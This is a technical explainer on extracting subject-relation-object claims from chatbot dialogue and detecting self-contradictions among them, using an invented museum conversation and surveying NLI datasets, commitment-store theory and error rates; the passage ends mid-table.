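# Extracting subject-relation-object claims from chatbot conversations and checking them for contradictions

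## What a store of a chatbot's claims contains

A chatbot built on a large language model can contradict something it said earlier in a conversation without indicating that its answer has changed. A program can look for such contradictions by reading the conversation turn by turn, reducing each statement to a short standard form, storing the results in a list, and comparing each new statement with the earlier ones. The obvious alternative is to give the whole transcript to another language model and ask it to find the contradictions. The practical question is how much the list adds to that method.

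Take an invented conversation about an invented museum. In turn 1 the chatbot tells a visitor that the Harbour Museum opens at 9 am. In turn 4 the visitor asks again when to arrive at the museum, and the chatbot answers that "it opens at 10". In turn 6 it adds that the museum is closed on Mondays. (A turn here means one message from the user plus the chatbot's reply. The turns in between have nothing to do with the museum.) A program that records what the chatbot said about the museum ends up with this:

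| Turn | Chatbot's words | Subject | Relation | Object | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The Harbour Museum opens at 9 am" | Harbour Museum | opens at | 9 am | affirmed |
| 4 | "It opens at 10" | Harbour Museum | opens at | 10 am | affirmed |
| 6 | "It is closed on Mondays" | Harbour Museum | open on | Monday | denied |

Only turns 1 and 4 conflict, because the museum cannot have both 9 am and 10 am as its normal opening time. The Monday closure is compatible with either time, because the normal opening time applies only to days when the museum is open.

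### Triples and claims

The subject, relation and object in each row form a triple, such as (Harbour Museum, opens at, 9 am). *Open Knowledge Extraction from Dialogue Using In-Context Learning* (Rook, 2025), a plan for doctoral research, formally defines a triple as (s, p, o), where s is in a set E of concepts, p is in a set P of relations, and o is in either E or a set L of literal values. In the example, the Harbour Museum belongs to E, "opens at" to P and 9 am to L. A collection of triples is a knowledge graph, so a claim store built from triples is a small knowledge graph with some extra columns.

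The extra columns matter because a triple alone doesn't show who asserted it. A claim is something a speaker has asserted, and the claim store, the accumulated record of claims from a conversation, keeps each one with its speaker and turn. These details, together with the claim's original wording, are its provenance. If the visitor rather than the chatbot had said that the museum opens at 10, the triple would be the same, but the two would be disagreeing and the chatbot would not have contradicted itself. Rook found a similar problem when trying Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a snippet of a meeting about data-browsing software. The model resolved the pronouns well and its triples were mostly accurate, but they did not show who wanted the data in a database, or whether (search, uses, data) described the current software or a suggestion for later.

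Polarity records whether a claim affirms or denies its triple. *Extracting triples from dialogues for conversational social agents* (Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2024) scores polarity as 1 or −1 and adds a score for certainty, so "Bob might be from England" becomes (Bob, be from, England) with polarity 1 and certainty 0.5. A claim can also depend on what two people say. In one example, one person asks "do you have kids?" and the other answers no. The resulting claim denies the triple (speaker, have, kids), although the answer contains neither the relation nor the object.

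Turn 4 of the museum conversation has a similar gap. "It" and "the Harbour Museum" refer to the same thing, which is called coreference. A program that stores the claim under "it" will miss the conflict. This is one reason claims are harder to extract from dialogue than from encyclopedia text.

Someone also has to decide which relations the program may use. Closed extraction works from a fixed list, so "opens at", "unlocks its doors at" and "welcomes visitors from" can all be recorded as one relation. Open extraction uses whatever phrase appears in the sentence. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) describes much the same split, calling the approaches schema-based and schema-free, and says the first offers consistency and the second adaptability. Open extraction can require more work later, since a large and varied set of relation phrases may need extensive clustering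 and standardising, as *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) notes. Varied wording is a serious problem for contradiction checking, because two triples that express the same relation in different words look unrelated. A closed list, however, misses claims on topics nobody foresaw. If it covers only opening times and closing days, the program will miss any contradiction in what the chatbot says about whether dogs are allowed in.

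### From conversation to comparison

The work has four stages, whichever kind of extraction the designer picks. First, the program extracts triples from the new reply. Second, it normalises them, mostly by giving all mentions of one thing the same name (entity normalisation). For example, "it" becomes "Harbour Museum". This stage also changes "10" to "10 am". Third, the program stores the results with their provenance. Fourth, it compares each new claim with the earlier ones.

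*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) describes a current system that follows this pattern to score chatbot conversations. A single call to a language model extracts the triples from a turn and labels each one with three things: which aspect of the subject it describes; whether it is a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothesis; and whether the relation allows one value at a time (an opening time) or several (the languages of the guided tours). The program merges a new subject with an old one when the two are close enough in meaning. Fixed rules, which depend partly on the labels, determine whether two triples conflict.

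A program can also compare sentences directly using natural language inference (NLI), which classifies whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. "The museum opens at 9 am" entails "the museum opens in the morning", contradicts "the museum opens at 10 am", and is neutral towards "the museum is closed on Mondays". *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) treated a chatbot's consistency as an NLI problem and used triples to build the training data. Crowdworkers attached a triple to each of 10,832 sentences in which people described an assigned character. Two sentences with the same triple counted as entailment, and two whose triples differed in certain ways, such as three sisters instead of four, counted as contradiction.

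Their best model classified 92.45% of the human-checked test pairs correctly from the sentences. The same type of model reached 99.69% when given the correct triples instead. The labels came from those triples, so a model that has them only needs to recover the labelling rules. The gap is therefore not strong evidence for using triples, but it does suggest that much of the difficulty lies in getting from the sentence to the right triple, which a claim store has to do for every reply.

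An LLM judge, the rival method mentioned at the start, is a language model that reads a text and gives a verdict or score. Here it would read all six turns and report whether the chatbot contradicts itself. This avoids maintaining a list of triples, any of which could be wrong. Shil and Samui object that nobody can establish whether a judge kept track of the earlier turns, whereas a store can display the two clashing entries. That is a good argument about auditing, but it doesn't show which method finds more contradictions, and their own system still relies on a language model to write the entries.

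Suppose a checker reports two contradictions in the museum conversation, 9 am against 10 am (right) and 9 am against the Monday closure (wrong). Its precision, the share of reports that are right, is 1/2. Its recall, the share of real contradictions it finds, is 1/1, since the conversation contains only one. F1, the usual combined score, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 2 × (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67.

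### False claims, contradictions and revisions

A contradiction is a pair of claims by the same speaker that cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. At least one of the claims must be false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Suppose the sign on the museum door says it opens at 10 am. Then the chatbot's claim in turn 1 was false, but comparing it with earlier claims could not have shown this because there were none. The contradiction appears only in turn 4, when the chatbot makes a true claim. If the sign says 9.30, both claims are false.

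Welleck and colleagues use "contradiction" more loosely, to include pairs of statements that the same person would be unlikely to make, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor". They acknowledge that these are not strict logical inconsistencies. A checker that does well on their data has partly learned which statements are unlikely to come from the same person.

A revision is a change or correction of an earlier claim that the chatbot openly acknowledges. If the chatbot had said in turn 4, "Sorry, I got that wrong, it opens at 10", the triples in the table would be the same, but there would be no contradiction to report. The triples leave out the words that mark the revision, which is a good reason to keep the original wording in the store.

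If the chatbot says 9 am every time anyone asks, but the doors open at 10 am, the store shows no contradiction even though the claim is false and a visitor who relies on it will arrive an hour early.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. A wrong answer counted as a self-consistent error if 15 more answers sampled for the same question all meant the same as the original. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly as the models grew, while other errors became much rarer. Detectors that look for disagreement between samples did badly on self-consistent errors. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, one such detector scored 0.46 on them and 0.88 on other errors, where 0.5 is random guessing.

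These were repeated answers to one question, outside any longer conversation, and the models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for a current chatbot. Whatever the rates, a checker that only compares a model with itself can't detect a mistake the model repeats consistently. Comparing it with a different model is more useful, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

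Some systems check whether claims are true before storing them. *VISTA* (2025) describes one that verifies each claim as the dialogue proceeds. It stores verified claims and claims outside the scope of the check, and leaves out those that the check contradicts or cannot support. If such a system had rejected 9 am in turn 1, the store would have held nothing for the 10 am in turn 4 to contradict. This filtering is sensible for a store of usable facts, but a record of what the chatbot has said would lose the entry needed to detect the contradiction.

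An entry shows that the chatbot produced certain words in a certain turn. It doesn't show what the model "believes", if the word applies to a model at all. Decades ago, philosophers who study argument drew the same distinction between what people say and what they believe.

### Commitment stores and common ground

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin described nearly the same device in *Fallacies* (1970). Hamblin wrote that speakers who have to stay consistent need a store of their previous statements and must be able to add each new statement to it without inconsistency, and called these stores commitment-stores. *A dialogue model of belief* (Walton 2010) quotes the passage, in which the stores "keep a running tally of a person's commitments" and need not match the person's real beliefs. Hamblin had worked for a computer company in the 1950s and wrote one of the first programming languages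 there (Walton and Johnson 2011, *Special Issue on Charles Hamblin*), which may be why the idea reads so much like a specification.

A commitment in this sense is a statement that someone has publicly accepted. Hamblin chose acceptance over belief because "believed" brings mental states to mind, and both parties can check the public record. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, takes the same view but adds a "dark side" to the store for unstated commitments, which others can only infer from a person's position or conduct. A store that a program fills by extracting what the chatbot said contains only stated commitments.

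The rules for changing a commitment store can be very simple. *A dialogue model of belief* describes one system in which making a statement S adds S to the speaker's store, and saying "no commitment S" deletes it. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) explains that Hamblin's own system has a move called "Resolve", which one party can use when the other is committed to both S and not-S. The other party must then withdraw one of them. The visitor makes this move by saying, "You told me 9 earlier, so which is it?"

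Krabbe considers some retraction necessary, because someone who never gives up a statement, even against a cogent argument, would hardly be a reasonable discussant. But constant retraction makes it impossible for the other side to build a case. Walton and Krabbe (1995), in *Commitment in Dialogue*, had already examined when a speaker must keep a commitment and when they may drop it. The answer depends on the type of conversation, and Krabbe expects an inquiry to be stricter than a deliberation. One retraction can also entail others. If the chatbot had advised the visitor to arrive at 8.45 to beat the queue, the correction to 10 am ought to retract that advice too, but the table above doesn't record which claims depend on which.

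The philosopher Robert Stalnaker developed the notion of common ground, which covers both parties at once. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) starts from the information that the participants in a conversation share and recognise that they share. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2024) lays out the simplest formal version, in which common ground is the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be, that fit what the parties have agreed so far. An assertion that the listener accepts removes the worlds in which it is false. After turn 1, only worlds in which the museum opens at 9 remain. Turn 4 removes all of them, leaving the set empty.

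A claim store is closer to Hamblin's idea, because it records a claim whether or not the listener agrees. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred says he saw a squirrel on the roof. Barney doubts it but accepts that Fred is committed to the claim. Likewise, a visitor who doubts the 9 am opening time can still hold the chatbot to it.

In Stalnaker's account, two people may treat something as common ground even though both know it is a pretence. Any claim store has to allow for this. If the visitor asks for a ghost story in which the Harbour Museum opens at midnight, a program that doesn't separate fiction from factual claims will add (Harbour Museum, opens at, midnight) to the store and wrongly report that the chatbot contradicted itself.

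## When two triples contradict each other

Recognising that two triples contradict each other requires background knowledge about the relation. The triples (Harbour Museum, opens at, 9 am) and (Harbour Museum, opens at, 10 am) conflict because a museum has one normal opening time. The triples (Harbour Museum, offers tours in, French) and (Harbour Museum, offers tours in, Spanish) have the same form, but both can be true because a museum can offer tours in several languages.

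*It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) defines contradiction in logical terms. A statement T contradicts a statement H outright if T entails not-H. Often, though, T and H are compatible on their own and contradict each other only when T and some background knowledge K together entail not-H. For opening times of 9 am and 10 am to contradict each other, K has to include the fact that these are different times and the rule that opening time is an exclusive relation. A relation R is exclusive if, for any subject x, whenever R(x, y₁) and R(x, y₂) are both true, y₁ = y₂. If the program has the wrong background knowledge, the same reasoning can produce a false alarm.

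### The conditions for a conflict

Two affirmed claims contradict each other if they meet seven conditions. They must have the same subject, the same relation and objects that can't both be right, and the relation must be exclusive. The same speaker must have made both claims, and the claims must be about overlapping times. They must also have the same modality, which here means that both are plain statements of fact rather than possibilities, advice or parts of a story.

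The chatbot's claims in turns 1 and 4 meet all seven conditions. Each row below has an invented pair of statements that breaks only one condition. A program that doesn't check that condition will wrongly report the pair as a contradiction.

| Condition not checked | Earlier statement | Later statement | Why both can stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | "The museum opens at 9 am" | "The museum café opens at 10" | The café keeps its own hours |
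| Same relation | "The museum opens at 9 am" | "It closes at 5 pm" | Opening and closing are different events |
| Incompatible objects | "The museum opens at 9 am" | "It opens at nine in the morning" | The two times are the same |
| Exclusive relation | "There are tours in French" | "There are tours in Spanish" | The museum can offer both |
| Same speaker | "The museum opens at 9 am" | Visitor: "No, it opens at 10" | The visitor is disagreeing with the chatbot |
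| Overlapping time | "The museum opens at 9 am" | "Last winter it opened at 10" | The hours have changed |
| Same modality | "The museum opens at 9 am" | "It might open at 10 if it snows" | The later time is only a possibility |

When one claim affirms something and the other denies it, they can conflict even if the relation isn't exclusive. For example, "there are tours in French" contradicts "there are no tours in French". Opposed relations, such as "recommends" and "advises against", work the same way. Denying a general claim also rules out the specific cases it covers, so "there are no guided tours" contradicts "there are tours in French". But "there are no tours in French" leaves room for other guided tours. For the same reason, Welleck and colleagues label "i have a sibling" and "i do not have a sister" as neutral in Dialogue NLI.

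A study by Ritter and colleagues shows how many false alarms a careless program could raise. From the thousand most common relations in triples extracted by a program from 117 million web pages, they took the 20 that their statistical method rated most likely to be exclusive. Of these, 15 really were. They then looked for subjects with more than one object and checked 8,844 apparently contradictory pairs by hand. Only 110, or 1.2%, were genuine contradictions.

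Their program filtered these pairs using lists of synonyms and places, among other things. At its best setting, 49% of the remaining false alarms came from ambiguous subjects, such as two men called John Smith. Another 34% came from places inside other places (Mozart was born in both Salzburg and Austria), 14% from synonyms such as "renal failure" and "kidney failure", and only 3% from extraction errors. A single conversation about one museum should contain fewer ambiguous names than the web does, and a current language model covers far more geography than their place list, which included only 41% of the locations. It is harder to work around the rarity of real contradictions.

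In *Finding Contradictions in Text*, de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) reject the strict logical test as too narrow to be useful. They count two sentences as contradictory if they are extremely unlikely to be true at the same time. This covers "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally", although each could have sold the other a boat. They also drop the same-speaker condition. If eyewitnesses say a man jumped over a station turnstile and leaked documents suggest he walked in casually, they want the program to report the contradiction. That makes sense for comparing news reports, but a program looking for a chatbot's self-contradictions has to track which speaker made each claim.

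They also collected 131 real contradictions, mostly from news and Wikipedia. About 56% involved opposite words, negation or mismatched numbers, which a program can often find without working out the full meaning of the sentences. Numbers still need some care, since "over 100" is compatible with 200. The rest depended on subtler wording, sentence structure or knowledge of the world. In one pair, one sentence reports that a parliamentary commission said a former minister did nothing wrong, and the other reports that the commission accused her. A program that stores these relations as "cleared" and "accuses" will miss the contradiction unless it treats the two as opposed.

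### Mutual, temporal and granularity conflicts

A designer can write the conditions as fixed rules or describe them to a language model in a prompt. *MemGraphRAG* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt. Its system builds a knowledge graph from documents so that a language model can answer questions about them. When a new triple becomes active, the system looks for stored triples that resemble it in meaning or structure. A language model is then given all of these triples and sorts any conflicts into three types.

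A mutual conflict is what most people would call a contradiction. Two triples have the same subject and the same exclusive relation but different objects, such as Shanghai and Beijing as someone's birthplace. Impossible loops, such as (A, father, B) and (B, father, A), are also mutual conflicts. Their subjects differ, so they don't meet the first condition in the table, but they still can't both be true.

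Temporal conflicts involve facts that can change but have only one value at a time, such as who is president. If the triples have dates and the periods overlap, the prompt defines this as a hard conflict. If the periods don't overlap, there is no conflict. If the dates are missing, the model should report only a suspected conflict and ask for the time ranges.

Granularity conflicts occur when two triples give different levels of detail, such as Shanghai and China as a birthplace. According to the prompt, these are usually compatible because one object contains the other, so most are false alarms that a contradiction checker should discard.

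The museum's opening time is hard to classify under this scheme. It can change, and neither triple has a date, so a model that follows the prompt closely might report only a suspected temporal conflict. Provenance is useful here too, because it links each triple to the conversation turn it came from. Both claims are in the present tense and were made a few minutes apart, so they almost certainly describe the same period.

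Wu and colleagues resolve each type of conflict differently. For a mutual conflict, a second model call compares the source passages and discards the triple with weaker support. In their example, the system keeps 1643 as Newton's year of birth and drops 1645, whereas a contradiction checker would have to keep both. For a temporal conflict, the system adds times to the triples. For a granularity conflict, it makes the relations more specific, for example by splitting "born in" into "born in city" and "born in country".

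Switching off conflict resolution lowered accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, from 69.40% to 66.95%. That suggests the step helps in answering questions, but it doesn't show how many conflicts the prompt finds or how often it sorts them correctly.

### Using triples to label contradictions

Dialogue NLI (Welleck et al.) applied similar conditions in reverse, using triples to produce pairs of contradictory sentences for training a classifier. Crowdworkers had attached the triples to character descriptions from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between people playing those characters. A program gave the same triple to a line of dialogue if the line contained the triple's object or closely resembled the description.

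They produced contradictions in three ways:

- A relation swap pairs sentences with opposed relations, such as liking cooking and disliking it.
- An entity swap keeps the relation and changes the object, so a short person becomes tall.
- A numeric swap replaces a number in the sentence with a different one.

The training set contains 310,110 pairs, of which 110,110 are contradictions. The validation and test sets contain 16,500 pairs each. Entity swaps supply 71% of the training contradictions, so most of these labels depend on the researchers' list of relations they assumed to be exclusive. Some entries on that list are doubtful, such as nationality and previous profession, because many people have two nationalities or have had two earlier jobs.

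Three crowdworkers checked each test pair, and Welleck and colleagues kept a pair in the final "gold" test set if at least two agreed with its label. This left 12,376 pairs, or 75%. They kept 88% of the numeric swaps but only 67% of the entity swaps. Some pairs may have failed because the program attached the wrong triple to a line of dialogue, but relations that aren't really exclusive would have the same effect. The best classifier scored 92.45% on the gold set and 88.20% on the full test set.

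A baseline model given only one sentence of each pair still got 51.52% right on the gold set, against 34.96% for always choosing the most common label, so single sentences evidently contain clues to the label. A model trained on SNLI, an older NLI dataset whose sentences come from image captions, got only 47.03% right.

Welleck and colleagues then used their classifier to help a chatbot choose its replies. The chatbot gave each candidate reply a score s, and the program lowered it using this formula:

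new score = s − λ(s₁ − s₁₀)c

Here s₁ and s₁₀ are the scores of the chatbot's first and tenth choices, and c is the classifier's confidence that the reply contradicts the character's description (zero if it predicts no contradiction). λ sets the strength of the penalty. The experiments use λ = 1, so if the classifier is certain that the first choice is contradictory, its score falls to that of the tenth.

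This worked well on test sets built for the purpose. In conversations about what the character has, the share of top-ranked replies that were contradictory fell from 32.5% to 8.96%. For likes it fell from 17.6% to 4.1%, and for attributes such as height from 8.0% to 5.7%. But the same triples that labelled the training data also labelled these replies, so the tests favour the classifier. Conversations with people, 100 for each version, provide better evidence. After an adjustment for how strict each person was, the contradiction rate fell from 0.25 to 0.16, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06, so the improvement is encouraging but far from certain. The program compared replies only with the character's description, and Welleck and colleagues left the comparison with the chatbot's own earlier replies to future work.

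Later researchers found that what a classifier learns from Dialogue NLI transfers only partly to other conversations. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, asked crowdworkers to continue existing conversations so that the last message contradicted something earlier. Their dataset, DECODE, covers general topics as well as personal facts. They trained the same model, RoBERTa, on each dataset and tested it on balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%:

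| Training data | Contradictions written by people | Contradictions by chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI | 76.54% | 75.26% |
| DECODE | 93.19% | 84.69% |

Training on DECODE clearly helped, although the score dropped by more than eight points when the contradictions came from real chatbots. Nie and colleagues also used their detector to choose replies for the chatbot BlenderBot. With one method of generating candidate replies, the detector flagged only 1.1% of the chosen replies as contradictory, while human judges found contradictions in 25.6%. The human figure was 31.8% without the detector, so it helped, but the detector is not a reliable grader of replies it was used to choose.

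*CDConv* (2022) likewise reports that ready-made NLI classifiers did much worse on its Chinese conversations than classifiers trained on them. Researchers have continued to use Dialogue NLI and DECODE, mainly to keep chatbots in character, as *MoCoRP* (2025) describes.

There is some evidence that breaking sentences into smaller parts helps when a classifier hasn't trained on the dataset. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) generates questions from one text, answers them from the other and compares the answers. A question such as "When does the museum open?" fixes the subject and relation, and the answers correspond to the objects. On Dialogue NLI, this method classified 74.49% of pairs correctly, against 67.42% for the same kind of NLI model applied directly to the sentences. Both only had to separate entailment from everything else, which is easier than the original three-way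 task. The gain suggests that triples could help in a similar way, although *Q²* didn't use them.

### Claims that conflict only together

Welleck and colleagues assumed that every contradiction lies in a pair of sentences. Suppose, though, that the chatbot makes these claims in three different turns:

- The museum is older than the lighthouse.
- The lighthouse is older than the customs house.
- The customs house is older than the museum.

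Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't, because the first two imply that the museum is older than the customs house, which contradicts the third. A program that only compares pairs will miss this, even if it judges every pair correctly. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (Song, Son and Lee, 2025) gives an example that doesn't require chaining claims together: a train arrives at either 8 or 9, it doesn't arrive at 8, and it doesn't arrive at 9.

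*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that larger groups can have the same problem. For any N of at least 3, there is a set of N(N − 1)/2 claims in which every pair is consistent but the whole set is not. The paper uses the term "minimal unsatisfiable subset" for a group of claims that can't all be true but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. The three claims about old buildings are one such group, and so are the 9 am and 10 am claims.

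A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy every condition in a set, can find these groups. For the buildings, a program would give each one an unknown founding year and turn "older than" into "has an earlier founding year than". The solver would then report that no three years fit. Many solvers can also return the conditions responsible, so someone checking the chatbot's claims can see which ones conflict.

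An ontology reasoner does a similar job using declared rules about types of things and the relations between them. The rules might state that a person has only one birthplace, or that nothing is both a museum and a lighthouse. By combining several rules and claims, the reasoner can find a conflict that isn't explicit in any stored triple.

Both tools need precisely stated claims and explicit background knowledge, which they apply literally. If no rule states that Leeds and Bristol are different places, an ontology reasoner given both as a person's birthplace may infer that they are the same place. This is standard behaviour in OWL, the usual language for such rules, because two names may refer to the same thing unless a rule excludes it. Extraction errors can also mislead these tools, since a single triple with its subject and object swapped can make a consistent set inconsistent. Writing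 the rules is manageable for a museum's hours and ticket prices, but He and colleagues consider this kind of formal checking often impractical for a chatbot that may talk about anything.

An alternative method from He and colleagues asks a language model whether a set of claims is consistent and, if it isn't, splits the set in half. If one half is inconsistent by itself, the search continues in that half. If each half is consistent by itself, the conflict must involve claims from both, so the method keeps one half as context while it narrows down the other, then swaps their roles. If the model makes no mistakes, finding a conflict among k of n claims takes a number of queries proportional to k log n. For three claims among 200, that is a few dozen queries, while checking every possible group of three would take 1,313,400. Real models do make mistakes, but He and colleagues report that their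 method kept substantially more valid claims than asking the model to handle the whole set at once.

Pairwise checking can make a model less likely to report contradictions that aren't there. Nie and colleagues compared a RoBERTa model that read each pair of messages separately with one that read the entire conversation as a single text. They then deleted the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, so that the right answer became "no contradiction". The pairwise model got 78.4% of these cases right and the other only 34.4%. The second model had apparently learned what a contradictory last message tends to look like. RoBERTa is tiny by current standards, so a modern LLM might not make the same mistake, but a test of any checker should include conversations edited in this way.

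### How the numbers add up

Some simple arithmetic shows what a pairwise checker is up against. The figures here are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

A store with 200 claims contains 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. If the claims are about 40 subjects, with five claims each, and the program compares only claims about the same subject, each subject has 10 pairs and the total falls by 98%, to 400. However, the program then never compares claims filed under different names, such as "it" and "Harbour Museum". Grouping by subject also separates the two claims in the father example.

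Errors at each stage multiply. Suppose the program extracts each claim with probability 0.8, links the two claims to the same subject with probability 0.9 and recognises the conflict with probability 0.9. If these events are independent, it finds

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.52

of the contradictions, or about 52%. Extraction counts twice because both claims have to reach the store. A perfect conflict check would raise the result only to 58%, while improving extraction from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it to 66%. Independence is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Two claims about opening times often have similar wording, so a program that extracts one is more likely to extract the other. If it always extracted both or neither, the original figure would be 65%.

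False alarms are a bigger problem. If 10,000 pairs include 10 real conflicts and the program wrongly reports 0.5% of the other pairs, then at 52% recall it finds about 5 real conflicts and raises about 50 false alarms. Only about one report in eleven is right. For half of its reports to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

Comparing fewer pairs helps here too. At the same 0.5% rate, 400 pairs would produce two false alarms and 19,900 would produce about 100. The rate would probably be higher for the 400 pairs, though, because claims about the same subject are easier to confuse than unrelated ones. Even two false alarms per conversation is a lot if the goal is to label whole conversations, because, as Song and colleagues point out, the chance of at least one grows with the number of statements. With 400 independent comparisons at 0.5%, the program would report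 a contradiction in about 87% of consistent conversations.

Nie and colleagues saw much the same effect in practice. Their best detector scored 84.69% on the balanced set of chatbot conversations but did far worse on every chatbot message in the original logs, where 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictory. It found 74.28% of the contradictions, but its precision was only 23.94%, or about three false alarms for every real contradiction. Some of the people in these chats had instructions to goad the chatbot into contradicting itself, so contradictions may well be rarer in ordinary conversations, which would lower precision further.

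A designer can reduce false reports by sending each reported pair, with its original wording, to a slower but more accurate checker. In the example with 10,000 pairs, this adds about 55 comparisons. The second checker could remove most of the 50 false reports, but it would not receive the five contradictions that the program missed.

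## How accurately models extract triples from dialogue

A program must extract and store two claims before it can compare them. Turn 4 of the museum conversation is a good test of extraction because the chatbot's reply, "it opens at 10", leaves out a lot.

### Extracting the claims from one turn

The designer first decides how much of the conversation the model will read. To extract triples from turn 4, the model needs the text back to turn 1, the only place the museum's full name appears. *AgenticAI-DialogGen* (Perera, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) supplies the whole conversation at once. One model call replaces words such as "I" and "you" with "speaker1" or "speaker2", and another extracts the triples and records the turn number for each.

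Giving the model the whole conversation works well once the conversation is finished. A program checking a live chatbot has only the turns so far, and rereading all of them after every reply takes more and more computation. The program could instead give the model the last few turns and a list of names already in the store. Either way, the instructions should say that the older turns are only for context. Otherwise the model may extract the 9 am claim again and assign it to turn 4.

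The instructions come next, usually with worked examples. Under the fairly typical prompt in *MemORAI* (2026), the model must extract only explicit statements, treat all participants equally, replace pronouns with speakers' names, and list the number of every message that contributed to a fact. In one example, a speaker called An says "I'm a designer at Apple" in message 0, which becomes two triples, (An, has role, designer) and (An, works at, Apple), both marked with a 0. Extracting only explicit statements also makes sense for a contradiction checker, because the chatbot shouldn't be faulted for something the extractor inferred.

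Shil and Samui add rules for simplifying subjects, such as removing possessives and locations, so that the same thing is more likely to get the same name each time. These rules can also remove details needed to tell things apart. If "the café in the Harbour Museum" becomes "café", the chatbot's claims about it can be confused with its claims about another café across the road.

The examples in a prompt also have to agree with its instructions. In the prompt that Vossen and colleagues wrote for the language model Llama 3.2, the instructions set polarity to 0 for questions, but the example "Who likes cats?" has a polarity of 1.

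The prompt also specifies an output format, or schema, usually in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. For turn 4, the output could look like this:

```json
{
  "claims": [
    {
      "speaker": "chatbot",
      "subject": "Harbour Museum",
      "relation": "opens at",
      "object": "10 am",
      "polarity": 1,
      "certainty": 1.0,
      "turn": 4,
      "quote": "it opens at 10"
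    }
  ]
}
```

The visitor's question produces no entry because it makes no claim. The claim in turn 6 would have the relation "open on", the object "Monday" and a polarity of −1. A model could also correctly write "closed on" with a polarity of 1. If it uses one version for turn 6 and the other for turn 12, a program comparing them has to treat them as equivalent.

Finally, ordinary code can check that the JSON is well formed, that every field has an allowed value, and that the quote appears word for word in the right speaker's part of the right turn. Perera and colleagues discard malformed triples and duplicates, and filter the rest by confidence score. These checks catch broken output and invented quotes, but not misreadings. If the model had written "10 pm" next to the same quote, the entry would have passed.

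### Why dialogue is harder than encyclopedia text

Most research on triple extraction has used written text, where a single sentence often contains the subject, relation and object. *Zero- and Few-Shots Knowledge Graph Triplet Extraction with Large Language Models* (Papaluca, Krefl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Abilene, Texas is in the United States." It lists an F1 score of 0.947 on WebNLG, a benchmark of fairly simple sentences, for UniRel, a model trained specifically for triple extraction.

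People in conversation leave out whatever the other person already knows. These invented exchanges show the main problems:

| Feature | Example | What the extractor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipsis (missing words) | Asked when the museum closes, the chatbot answers "At 5" | Take the subject and relation from the question |
| Yes or no answer | Asked if there are tours in French, it answers "Yes" | Turn the question into a claim by the chatbot |
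| Pronoun | "It opens at 10" | Find out what "it" refers to |
| Hedge | "I think it opens at 10" | Record a certainty below 1 |
| Question | The visitor asks, "Is it free on Sundays?" | Store nothing |
| Fact spread over turns | "There's one late opening a week", then two turns later "Thursday, until 9" | Combine the two statements |

Some answers are more indirect than this. In an example from Vossen and colleagues, one person asks whether the other will be watching a new drama that evening, and the other replies that they have no time to start a new series. The annotation marks (speaker1, watch, new drama) as denied, with a certainty of 0.8. In another example, someone asked about wanting to live in New York answers that the city is "too busy and loud". The annotation marks this as a denial that the speaker likes living there, with a certainty of 0.5. Both readings are sensible, but many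 people like living in busy, loud cities. A contradiction checker should probably leave such inferences out, or at least mark them as inferred.

In Rook's meeting example, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted mostly accurate triples but lost who had proposed what. One participant asks whether they are still going to put the data into a database. The other says yes for the parts relevant to the search, and the first then suggests reading their classes from the database as well. As plain triples, the question, the partial agreement and the suggestion all look like facts about the software.

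Rook proposes an ontology that links each assertion to its speaker, utterance and time, a dataset of hand-annotated conversations, and prompts with examples automatically chosen for their similarity to the input dialogue. This is still only a plan, and the Gemini test used a single snippet and wasn't scored. Still, Gemini handled the pronouns well, which suggests that for newer models the harder part may be recording who said something and whether they meant it as a fact.

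### The most direct test

Vossen and colleagues ran the most direct test of extracting triples from conversation. They took three-turn fragments from three collections of English dialogue: PersonaChat, the role-play conversations also used for Dialogue NLI; DailyDialog, which comes from websites for English learners; and Circa, which contains indirect answers to yes-or-no questions. They report 1,117 fragments and 4,786 triples in their table, but 941 fragments and 3,899 annotations in the text.

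Three of the researchers marked the words that formed each subject, relation and object, along with any words showing denial or uncertainty. On a pilot set, agreement between annotators averaged an F score of 0.773 for whole triples and was higher for the separate parts, at 0.916 for subjects, 0.894 for objects and 0.872 for relations. Even people who had designed the task together often disagreed about a complete triple, so a program can't reasonably be expected to score close to 100%.

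They also wrote 331 single-turn test items, including 88 plain statements such as "I have three white cats". The 2024 preprint compares six extractors on these:

- a hand-written grammar with 12 rules for breaking a sentence into phrases
- patterns based on spaCy, a program that analyses sentence structure
- Stanford OpenIE, an extractor trained on Wikipedia
- multilingual BERT (mBERT) and ALBERT, two small language models that the researchers trained on their annotated fragments
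- Llama 3.2, prompted with ten examples

The table gives the percentage of the 88 statements that each extractor got right:

| Extractor | Whole triple | Subject | Relation | Object |
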